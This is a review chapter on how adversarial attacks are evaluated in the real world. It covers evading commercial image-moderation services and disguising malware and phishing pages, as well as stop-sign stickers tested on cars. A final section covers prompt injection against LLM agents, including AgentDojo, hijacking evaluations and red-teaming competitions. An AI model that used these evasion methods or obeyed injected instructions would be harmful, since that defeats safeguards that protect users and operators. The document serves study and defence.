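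### Commercial services in 2025 and 2026

The largest of the recent tests used no search at all. Alecci and colleagues made simple changes to images and sent them to three moderation services, for a total of about 600,000 queries. They compared the services on 1,000 pornographic images and counted a success when a service flagged the original but not the altered version. The column headings give the number of images each service flagged at first, which is the denominator:

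| Change | Amazon Rekognition (962) | Google SafeSearch (985) | OpenAI omni-moderation (912) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Colours inverted | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Random black and white pixels | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

In the last row, each noisy image had to keep a structural similarity to the original of at least 0.6, where 1 means identical. Without this limit, noise of some strength got 99.56% of the images past OpenAI's service. That figure is weaker evidence about the service, because strong enough noise destroys the picture.

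Inverting the colours applies one function to every pixel, as in Laidlaw and Feizi's functional threat model, but the change is far larger than they allow. Inversion succeeded more often against OpenAI's service on other material. It worked on 34.66% of the 704 images that the service had flagged in a set covering sexual content, violence and self-harm, and on 21.47% of 1,337 flagged memes. The service had flagged less than a quarter of each collection, so many of these images may have been borderline cases whose result a small change could reverse. Amazon's and Google's results also depend on the cut-offs for flagging an image, which Alecci and colleagues had to choose themselves.

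Optimised attacks do better on services that label ordinary photos. Liu and colleagues changed each pixel value by up to 0.05 and report success rates of 100% on Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, 90% on Baidu and 75% on Tencent, with an average of about 20 queries per image. They generally test on 200 images. *GreedyPixel* (2025) also attacked Google's and Amazon's services, but it shows only examples in which the score for the right label falls, which doesn't always make the service's answer wrong.

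Some labelling services make many mistakes even without an attack. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), Tencent's service labelled 47.0% of unaltered images correctly, and 17.5% after one of the transfer attacks. Its error rate therefore rose from 53.0% to 82.5%. If the attack didn't correct any mistakes, it succeeded on 29.5/47.0, or 63%, of the images the service had labelled correctly before.

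The definition of success also varies. Baidu's service can recognise over 100,000 categories, so a new top label may be only a near-synonym of the old one. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) therefore also counted how often the right label dropped out of the top five. It used 60 images and reports a lead over other attacks of at least 5 percentage points, or three images. *DP-TRAE* (2025), which refines a transfer attack with queries, succeeded against Baidu's top three labels on 92% of 50 images. With so few images, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 81% to 97%.

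For face recognition, the threshold for a match can determine the result. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) used 99 to 300 images to test alterations meant to stop commercial services from recognising people in photos. Testers would normally set the threshold so that the system wrongly matches 1% of pairs of different people. But on Amazon Rekognition, no pair of different people scored above 10, so the data didn't determine a single threshold. The paper therefore gives a range of results, with protection of 74% at best.

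### When the interface distorts the result

A service usually processes an input before the model receives it, and this can remove the attack. Suppose the service shrinks photos by averaging blocks of four pixels. An attack that changes four pixels from 0.50 to 0.53, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.53 has no effect, because their average is still 0.50. The tester might conclude the model is robust, but an attacker who knew about the resizing could raise all four pixels to 0.53 instead. Rounding pixels to the 256 brightness levels of an image file can also remove small changes, and Debenedetti and colleagues think this is probably why the commercial detector was harder to evade than their laboratory models.

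Rate limits can end a test too early. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) gives the limits of Microsoft's Azure Face service as 20 requests a minute for free users and 10 a second by default for paying users. At 1,752 queries per image, HopSkipJump would take about 12 days to test 200 images on the free tier and nearly 10 hours on the paid tier. Testers may therefore allow fewer queries, which makes the model look stronger. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the ADBA attack succeeded against the same network on 22.5% of images with 50 queries and on 93.5% with 1,000.

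The provider can also change the model without telling anyone. If the constant in the toy filter went from −1 to 0.5, a message disguised with two office words would score 0.5 instead of −1, and the filter would block it. A tester who tried one attack before the update and another after it might attribute the difference to the attacks. A name such as "omni-moderation-latest" doesn't identify the version tested, so the test may be impossible to repeat later. Sending a fixed set of images at the start and end of a test can reveal some updates, but it doesn't restore access to the old model.

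Random outputs interfere with the search. Suppose the toy filter added a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to every score. The noise would hide the change of 0.15 that revealed the weight of *c*, and one wrong answer could send a binary search to the wrong side of the boundary. The filter would seem to resist both attacks, but a message with a true score of 0.2 would pass 30% of the time, and a spammer who sent it ten times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one copy through.

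## What must an attack preserve to work outside the laboratory?

Someone who uploads a photo to a labelling service controls every pixel value in the file. Other attackers have to change a real object, such as a program, a web page or a road sign, and the system then computes the model's input from it. Malware must still run after the change, and a phishing page must still fool its victim. A sticker on a road sign has to work at different distances and angles, and in changing light.

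### From numbers back to objects

A model's feature space consists of the numbers it works with, and the problem space consists of the emails, programs and signs behind them. A feature mapping φ turns an object *z* into its features *x* = φ(*z*). An attacker who has calculated better features must then find an object that has them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. For the message (1, 1, 0), the smallest disguise against the toy spam filter raises *c* to 4/3, but an email can only contain a whole number of office words. Raising *c* to 2 is possible, but the attacker still has to decide which words to add and where to put them. This is much less of a problem for image files, where an attacker can set each pixel separately.

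Real changes also have side effects. Suppose the sender gets the two office words by pasting in a paragraph from a genuine email, and the paragraph happens to contain a sales phrase. The features become (2, 1, 2), which score 1, so the filter still blocks the message. Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of the finished object as

φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

Here *T* is what the attacker does to the object, δ is the change they wanted and η is the side effect, which is (1, 0, 0) in this case. Side effects can help or hurt the attack, and with software the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance. The sender has to try the pasted paragraph, see what it does and adjust. A third office word would bring the score down to −0.5.

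Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on the altered object:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the change automatically with the means they have. With programs, this often means adding code but not removing any.
- **Preserved semantics.** The object must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests on which both versions have to give the same results.
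- **Plausibility.** A person who inspects the object must take it for a genuine one. This is hard to check automatically.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive whatever happens before the model sees the object, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Earlier attacks often broke the last of these rules. One attack on Android malware detectors only added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The malware kept working, but a defender could undo the disguise by looking for permissions the app never uses.

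Pierazzi and colleagues also prove when a real attack can exist. Some allowed change to the features must alter the model's answer. If a sender can only add office words and the filter gives those words no weight, no email will evade it. But finding a suitable change to the features guarantees a working object only if the attacker can produce every allowed combination of features. If that holds for only some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those.

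### Malware that still runs

To test these ideas, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, an Android malware detector that records whether an app contains certain components, such as permissions and web addresses. It feeds the results to a linear classifier, much like the toy filter. The attack copies code from harmless apps:

1. Choose a feature found in harmless apps, and find the code that produces it in one of them.
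2. Extract that code with all the functions it calls.
3. Extract the statements that prepare its inputs, so that the copied code forms a working unit.
4. Insert the unit into the malicious app without removing anything.

The side effects are the features that the copied code brings with it. In experiments with 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the attack got past both DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly to force an attacker to change more features. Each disguised app took a few minutes on average, and the researchers generated thousands. They assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector, so the experiment shows that working disguises can be built quickly, but not that an outsider would find them. It also covers only detectors that examine an app's code without running it.

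*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) explains in a case study of Windows malware that gradients can still guide an attack on hand-designed features, as long as the attacker can then make the changes in a real file.

That condition is harder to meet in network intrusion detection, where the features depend on each other. An attacker who sends more packets also sends more bytes and probably keeps the connection open longer. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical in this field, partly for this reason and partly because outsiders can't see the detector's gradients or query it.

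### Objects that work from many angles

A physical object has to fool the model in many different photos, none of which the attacker takes. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a method for this called expectation over transformation (EOT):

maximise over *x*′ the average over *t* of log P(*ŷ* | *t*(*x*′)), subject to the average over *t* of *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Each *t* is a randomly chosen condition, such as a rotation, distance or light level, and *ŷ* is the answer the attacker wants. The budget ε limits how different the altered object looks from the original under those conditions. The toaster patch came from the same kind of averaging.

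Suppose a detector reports a stop sign when its score *s* is above 0, and an unaltered sign scores 1.5. A sticker with a fine pattern lowers the score by 3 at close range but has no effect from far away, because the camera blurs the pattern. A coarse pattern lowers the score by 2 at both distances. If the probability of missing the sign is 1/(1 + e^*s*), and half of the sampled photos are from far away, the average log-probability of a miss is −0.95 for the fine pattern and −0.47 for the coarse one. Expectation over transformation (EOT) maximizes this average, so it selects the coarse pattern, which hides the sign at both distances.

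If only one photo in ten is from far away, the fine pattern's average rises to −0.35 and EOT selects it, although the model still detects the sign at that distance. The result therefore depends heavily on the conditions the attacker chooses, and a good average can hide a condition in which the attack fails.

For solid objects, the method treats computer rendering as part of the transformation. The program wraps a pattern around a digital model of the object, renders the object from many viewpoints and adjusts the pattern. The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the classifier mistook it for a rifle from most angles.

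A year before that work, another group printed patterns on eyeglass frames to make face recognition misidentify the wearer. Pierazzi and colleagues cite these frames as an example of researchers asking people whether the result looked realistic.

Road signs became the standard example. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in all the laboratory photos and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

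A reply the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), argued that the attack did not yet work on standard object detectors. The stickers had been optimised against a classifier, which only has to name the sign in a picture, while a detector also has to find the sign in the whole scene. Attacks on detectors followed in 2018. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions.

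### Stop signs and four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked how widely such attacks work. They used three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, in which stickers on a sign stop a model from detecting it. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. Car makers don't publish their models either, so the team optimised the stickers on two open models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars' models.

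The tests covered four car models from 2023 and 2024. One read only stop signs, one read both stop and speed-limit signs, and two read only speed-limit signs, which made five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two substitute models, there were 30 combinations. Each combination involved three drives past the sign at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, always on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

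Two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. Those two worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in every run. Both were attacks on stop signs, tested on the car that read both kinds of sign. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% on models the attacks weren't optimised for, although they mostly measured success on individual video frames.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as being there. One clear view is enough for such a car, so a hiding attack has to succeed the whole time the sign is in view. An attack that makes a car see a sign that doesn't exist needs to succeed only once. If the sign is in view for *m* periods, each long enough to be remembered, and an attack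 works in each with probability *f*, the chances are

hiding a sign: *f*^*m*

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

With *f* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and faking 96.9%. Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas in which *f* can differ with distance, and applied it to outdoor tests of printed stickers on open models:

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | White-box success, average over frames | White-box success, allowing for memory |
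|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car that stores the signs it detects would still register it. FTE, the attack with the highest published transfer rate, didn't work on any of the cars.

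But memory can't be the whole explanation. One of the four cars showed no such memory, and all six sticker designs failed on it, while the two successes were on a car that did. The formulas also treat each period as independent. A sticker that works at one moment will often work at the next, and in that case multiplying the probabilities makes hiding look harder than it is.

The result also depends heavily on how quickly a car memorises a sign, which Wang and colleagues know only to be a second or less. At 30 mph, a sign that comes into view at 30 metres stays in view for about 2.2 seconds. If an attack works with probability 0.9 in each memorising period, it hides the sign 79% of the time when that period is a full second, but only 0.9% of the time when it is a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range of times.

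The slow driving may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so on the roof it had far more chances to detect the sign. Wang and colleagues also didn't try to make the cars detect fake signs, which their formulas suggest is easier than hiding real ones. Against models it wasn't optimised for, SIB's version for faking signs reached 64.2%, while its hiding version reached 12.4%.

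With only three runs per combination, the measured success rates are very uncertain. If an attack failed in all three runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0% to about 71%, and if it succeeded in all three, the interval is about 29% to 100%. Wang and colleagues think more runs would probably have given the same results, because each run already gives the car several chances to detect the sign. Testing their 14 signs, two of them unaltered, three times each took over two hours per car. They estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, and the light would have changed completely by then.

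### What real attackers do

None of this tells us whether attackers use such methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then got data from a security company whose phishing detector compares web pages using deep learning. In July 2022, the detector marked about 9,000 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. (Another account of the study gives 4,600.)

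Most of these phishing pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 evasive pages and found that the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of them, which requires no optimisation or knowledge of the model. Because the researchers selected these 100 pages, the sample doesn't show how common such techniques are among phishing pages.

The sample would also have missed any page that an attacker had successfully optimised for maximum confidence, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files, because the detector would not have marked it as uncertain and the analysts would not have seen it. On the question in their title, Apruzzese and colleagues concede in their slides that they "cannot prove it (yet)". Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense* still cites their work for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker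 using gradients to evade intrusion detection.

Attackers have good reasons to prefer simple methods. Facebook's spam defence, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several layers that each mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, and few messages reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond at once, so a spammer can't easily tell why a message was caught.

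Attackers can also use skill in place of computation. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608, and both relied only on their own expertise. The third-place team submitted first and the winners submitted last, so using fewer queries may have taken more working time.

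Attempts to fool identity checks are common. ID.me, a US company that verifies people's identity online, counted more than 80,000 of them in late 2020. This number excludes attempts that nobody noticed and doesn't show how many people got through.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest recent study of phishing pages, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They used 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 to test detectors that recognise copies of well-known sites by their appearance. They report that attackers got past the detectors mainly by exploiting a weakness in the sequence of checks, imitating harmless logos, or making simple changes such as removing a logo or altering its colour.

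The table gives results for three of the seven detectors. All three compare logos with a reference list, which Ji and colleagues had updated with newer logos.

| Detector | Phishing pages caught, brands on the list (312,355) | Phishing pages caught, all brands (451,514) | False alarms on legitimate pages (2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 87.97% | 70.47% | 16.24% |
| Involution | 84.77% | 66.67% | 3.96% |
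| PhishIntention | 66.22% | 52.68% | 0% |

PhishIntention avoids false alarms partly by checking whether a page asks for login details. Phishers can get around this check by leaving the login form off the page that the detector sees.

Many of the missed pages probably involved no evasion. With the older list of logos, Phishpedia caught 74.46% of pages imitating known brands, so updating the list alone made a difference of 13.5 points. An out-of-date list and a deliberate disguise produce the same error, so the detection rate can't be used to tell them apart. Ji and colleagues therefore went through 6,000 failures by hand and identified 13 kinds of visible change. When they applied such changes to the logos of 110 popular sites, the logo-based detectors often failed, as they did with optimised noise.

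The collection is also selective. It began with 15.7 million addresses reported to an industry group, so it leaves out pages that nobody reported. The researchers could open only 39% of the addresses, because many phishing sites had already gone offline. They also took at most 1,000 pages from each group of similar pages, to keep a few heavily copied brands from dominating. The percentages therefore don't describe the average phishing page on the web.

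The security vendor Push Security describes newer phishing kits that generate a different layout, background, logo and colours for each page. Its undated guide *Visual obfuscation* says that a blur or colour shift too slight for people to notice can be enough to defeat comparison with the real site. The guide gives no success rates, and the company sells protection against such attacks. If this description is right, attackers are automating small changes without calculating gradients.

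### Testing the finished object

In a realistic test, testers start with an object that works, change it, and check that it still works before counting the attack as a success. For malware, they can run the original and altered files in an isolated environment and compare how the two files behave. Matching behavior in these runs doesn't prove that the files always behave the same way, because malware may contain functions that the runs never trigger.

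A phishing page has to deceive people, so some researchers have studied its potential victims as well as the detectors. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, studied how people respond to evasive pages, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, studied how people perceive them. According to Ji and colleagues, user studies have found that pages with altered visual elements threaten people as well as detectors. Without such studies, a tester might count an attack as successful when the page gets past the detector but looks so odd that nobody types in a password.

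Keeping an attack cheap and realistic often makes it weaker. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) found that their realistic evasion attempts lowered phishing detectors' performance by 3 to 10%. They call some detectors immune to the most realistic attacks because a statistical test found no significant effect (*p* = 0.22), but a small effect could still exist. Even a drop of a few per cent could matter in practice, since a phisher can put up many pages cheaply.

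Testers can also include an attacker who doesn't use gradients. Nasr and colleagues simulated one when they tested the file-type model behind Gmail's malware detection. They chose candidate changes at random and kept the rest of their attack the same. Comparing the two versions shows how much the gradient contributes, and so how much a defender would gain by hiding the model.

The human work an attack requires is the hardest thing to measure. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. A comparison based only on queries and computing will make an optimised attack seem to take less effort than one that takes an experienced phisher an afternoon, even if the optimised attack took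 months to develop.

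## How are input attacks on language models and agents tested?

Attacks on language models, and on the AI agents that use them to carry out tasks, often aim to make the system do something, such as forward a file. Testers have to judge the success of these behavioural attacks by what the system did, since there may be no correct label and no original input to compare with. When testing a phishing detector, by contrast, testers know the correct label, because a phishing page is still a phishing page after its author recolours the logo.

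### Legal moves that beat a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other opponent. A perturbation budget does not apply here, because the attacker isn't altering an existing game.

The researchers trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when planning ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This is grey-box access, meaning the adversary could query the network but had no access to its weights.

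One adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without lookahead, to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had been set to use, and it won 99.9% of games. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

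The adversary must be winning by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by being better at Go, because amateurs can beat the adversary, while KataGo beats professionals. Training the adversary also took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human experts have since learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Because the adversary learns from many games and then wins new ones, it comes close to a functional attack in NIST's sense, although it also searches for good moves during each game.

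KataGo's developer added ring positions to the program's training, after which it never lost to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained that adversary further against the defended program. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. After nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, a newly trained adversary still won 81% of games against the final program at a moderate search setting. Switching KataGo to a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness. Most of the reliable attacks were variants of the ring, with differences that hardly matter to a human player. The defences made some attacks less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

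### Instructions and data in one text

Prompt injection is the main behavioural attack on language models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI calls an injection direct when a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. In an indirect injection, the malicious instructions are in material the model receives through a tool, such as an email or a web page. The user is then usually the victim, and the attacker may never interact with the system. Users also attack a model's safeguards, trying to get it to do things its developer wants it to refuse.

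Indirect injection is possible because a language model receives everything as one text. For an email assistant, that text contains the developer's rules, the user's request and any emails the assistant has opened. Labels can show where each part begins, but the model has to learn to treat the parts differently, and it may fail to. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes this as a new form of an old computer security problem, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A conventional database program can avoid the problem by receiving commands separately from the values they apply to.

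An injection can be an ordinary sentence, unlike the trigger words that fool a text classifier. A request to forward an invoice is legitimate when the user types it but an attack when a stranger puts it in an email, so a tester can't tell from the wording alone whether the agent should have followed it.

### A test with two tasks

Many agent tests follow the design that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced. A single test runs like this:

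1. The tester chooses one of four simulated environments (an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency or a bank) and fills it with invented emails, appointments or payments. The agent can read and change these using tools, such as a calendar search.
2. The tester picks a user task, for example finding out how many appointments the user has today.
3. They pair it with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants, for example sending a security code to an outside address.
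4. The software inserts the attacker's text into something the agent will read while doing the user's task, such as an appointment's description.
5. The agent works on the user's request, calling tools as it needs them.
6. Ordinary program code compares the environment before and after the run. One function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it completed the attacker's.

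The original version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases. By June 2026 there were over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which it completes the attacker's task. Suppose 100 attacked runs end like this:

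| What the agent completed | Runs |
|---|---|
| Only the user's task | 60 |
| Both tasks | 15 |
| Only the attacker's task | 5 |
| Neither task | 20 |

These hundred runs can produce three different attack success rates. The targeted rate is 20%. Utility under attack is 60%, and Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the remaining 40% as an untargeted attack success rate, because the attack may have stopped the agent from doing its job properly in those runs. In a human competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attack counted only if the agent completed both tasks, which would give a rate of 15% here.

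An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so the usefulness scores are essential. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more injections than a rival defence under one attack. But discarding a document also removes the information the agent needs, and the agent completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks.

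A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent isn't competent enough to carry out the attack. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried. AgentDojo therefore also runs each injection task on its own, as if the user had asked for it. If an agent completes a task only 50% of the time when the user requests it, a 10% attack success rate is weaker evidence that the agent resists attacks than it seems.

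The tests also favour some defences. Debenedetti and colleagues tried one that makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted data. An agent that has to summarise emails then has no tool for sending them. This defence reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, but it can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the cases, or when the agent can't plan its tools in advance.

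Agents sometimes have to follow instructions they find in documents. In AgentDojo, one user asks the agent to pay a bill stored as a text file, so the agent must act on the payment details in the file. An agent that ignored all such content would be safe but couldn't complete this task. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful third-party instructions, so a defence can't score well just by ignoring them.

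Some injections affect only an agent's judgement. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a hotel listing with hidden text that makes the agent recommend that hotel. The agent uses the right tools and completes the request, and its recommendation may be reasonable, so no single recommendation would prove that the attack had worked. A tester could instead run the request many times with and without the hidden text. If the agent chose the hotel in 20% of the runs without the text and 70% of the runs with it, the attack's effect would be 50 percentage points.

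### New attacks and human attackers

AgentDojo comes with a few ready-made attacks that aren't designed for any particular model. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tests how much this matters. The agent under attack used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. Testers from the US and UK institutes developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace environment, then tried them on the remaining tasks. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so they didn't depend on details of the workspace tasks.

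CAISI also looked separately at five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others. Downloading and running a malicious script often succeeded and could give the attacker control of the user's computer, yet it counts the same in the average as sending the harmless email.

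Public competitions bring in many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. For actions that the agent's rules prohibited, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The paper's overall rate of 12.7% must use a different denominator or average, because 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%.

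A later competition covered only indirect injection. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were spread evenly over the models, a 0.5% rate would mean about 100 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. The rates include participants' early drafts and failed ideas, so they don't measure how often a skilled attacker's best attempt would succeed.

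CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models weren't consistently more secure. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, has kept running such contests. The one that opened in October 2026 offered $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

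### Developers' own results

Developers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If these are shares of single attempts, 0.01% of direct injections and 2.87% of indirect ones succeeded. In September, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on IPI, an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

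The table lists earlier results, newest first. TechRepublic reported the GPT-5.6 figure, which comes from OpenAI's own tests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the IPI figures from Anthropic's Opus 5 card. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 results, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the Opus 4.5 results.

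| Date | Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 1 | 3.77% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | IPI benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | IPI benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark (Meta) | IPI benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
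| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Older Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |

Models have clearly improved on the IPI benchmark, but results from different tests aren't comparable. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in the coding test, but attacks in the graphical test usually succeeded within 200 attempts. Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0.5% in the public competition and 4.7% on the older benchmark. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. That rate is a percentage of individual attacks, and the attacker got 100 attempts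 per environment, so even at 1.4% the attacker could have eventually succeeded in a large share of the environments.

The IPI benchmark may also understate what an attacker could do to a particular model. It uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, and Anthropic helped develop it. VentureBeat reports that an attack tool that adapts to its target succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment without safeguards, and 2.09% with them. That is 14 times the model's single-attempt rate on IPI without safeguards, and 4 times with them, although the scenarios also differed.

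For browser agents, Opus 5's attack success rate was 0% across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of vulnerable scenarios would run from 0% to 2.8%. But testers chose the scenarios, and real attackers will look for ones the testers missed. After 6,000 public attempts at prompt injection failed, Willison (2026) still advised against using a model where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

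The results above describe older models, since Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Gray Swan now also publishes its own results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often attacks succeeded within 15 attempts: 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights are public.

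### How retries add up

The formula for faking a road sign also applies to retries, because the attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that fails 98% of the time (*p* = 0.02) would therefore have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

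Measured success rates usually grow more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate of 4.7% would rise to 38% after ten independent attempts and 99% after 100, but the reported figures are 33.6% and 63%. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five injection tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded on every task.

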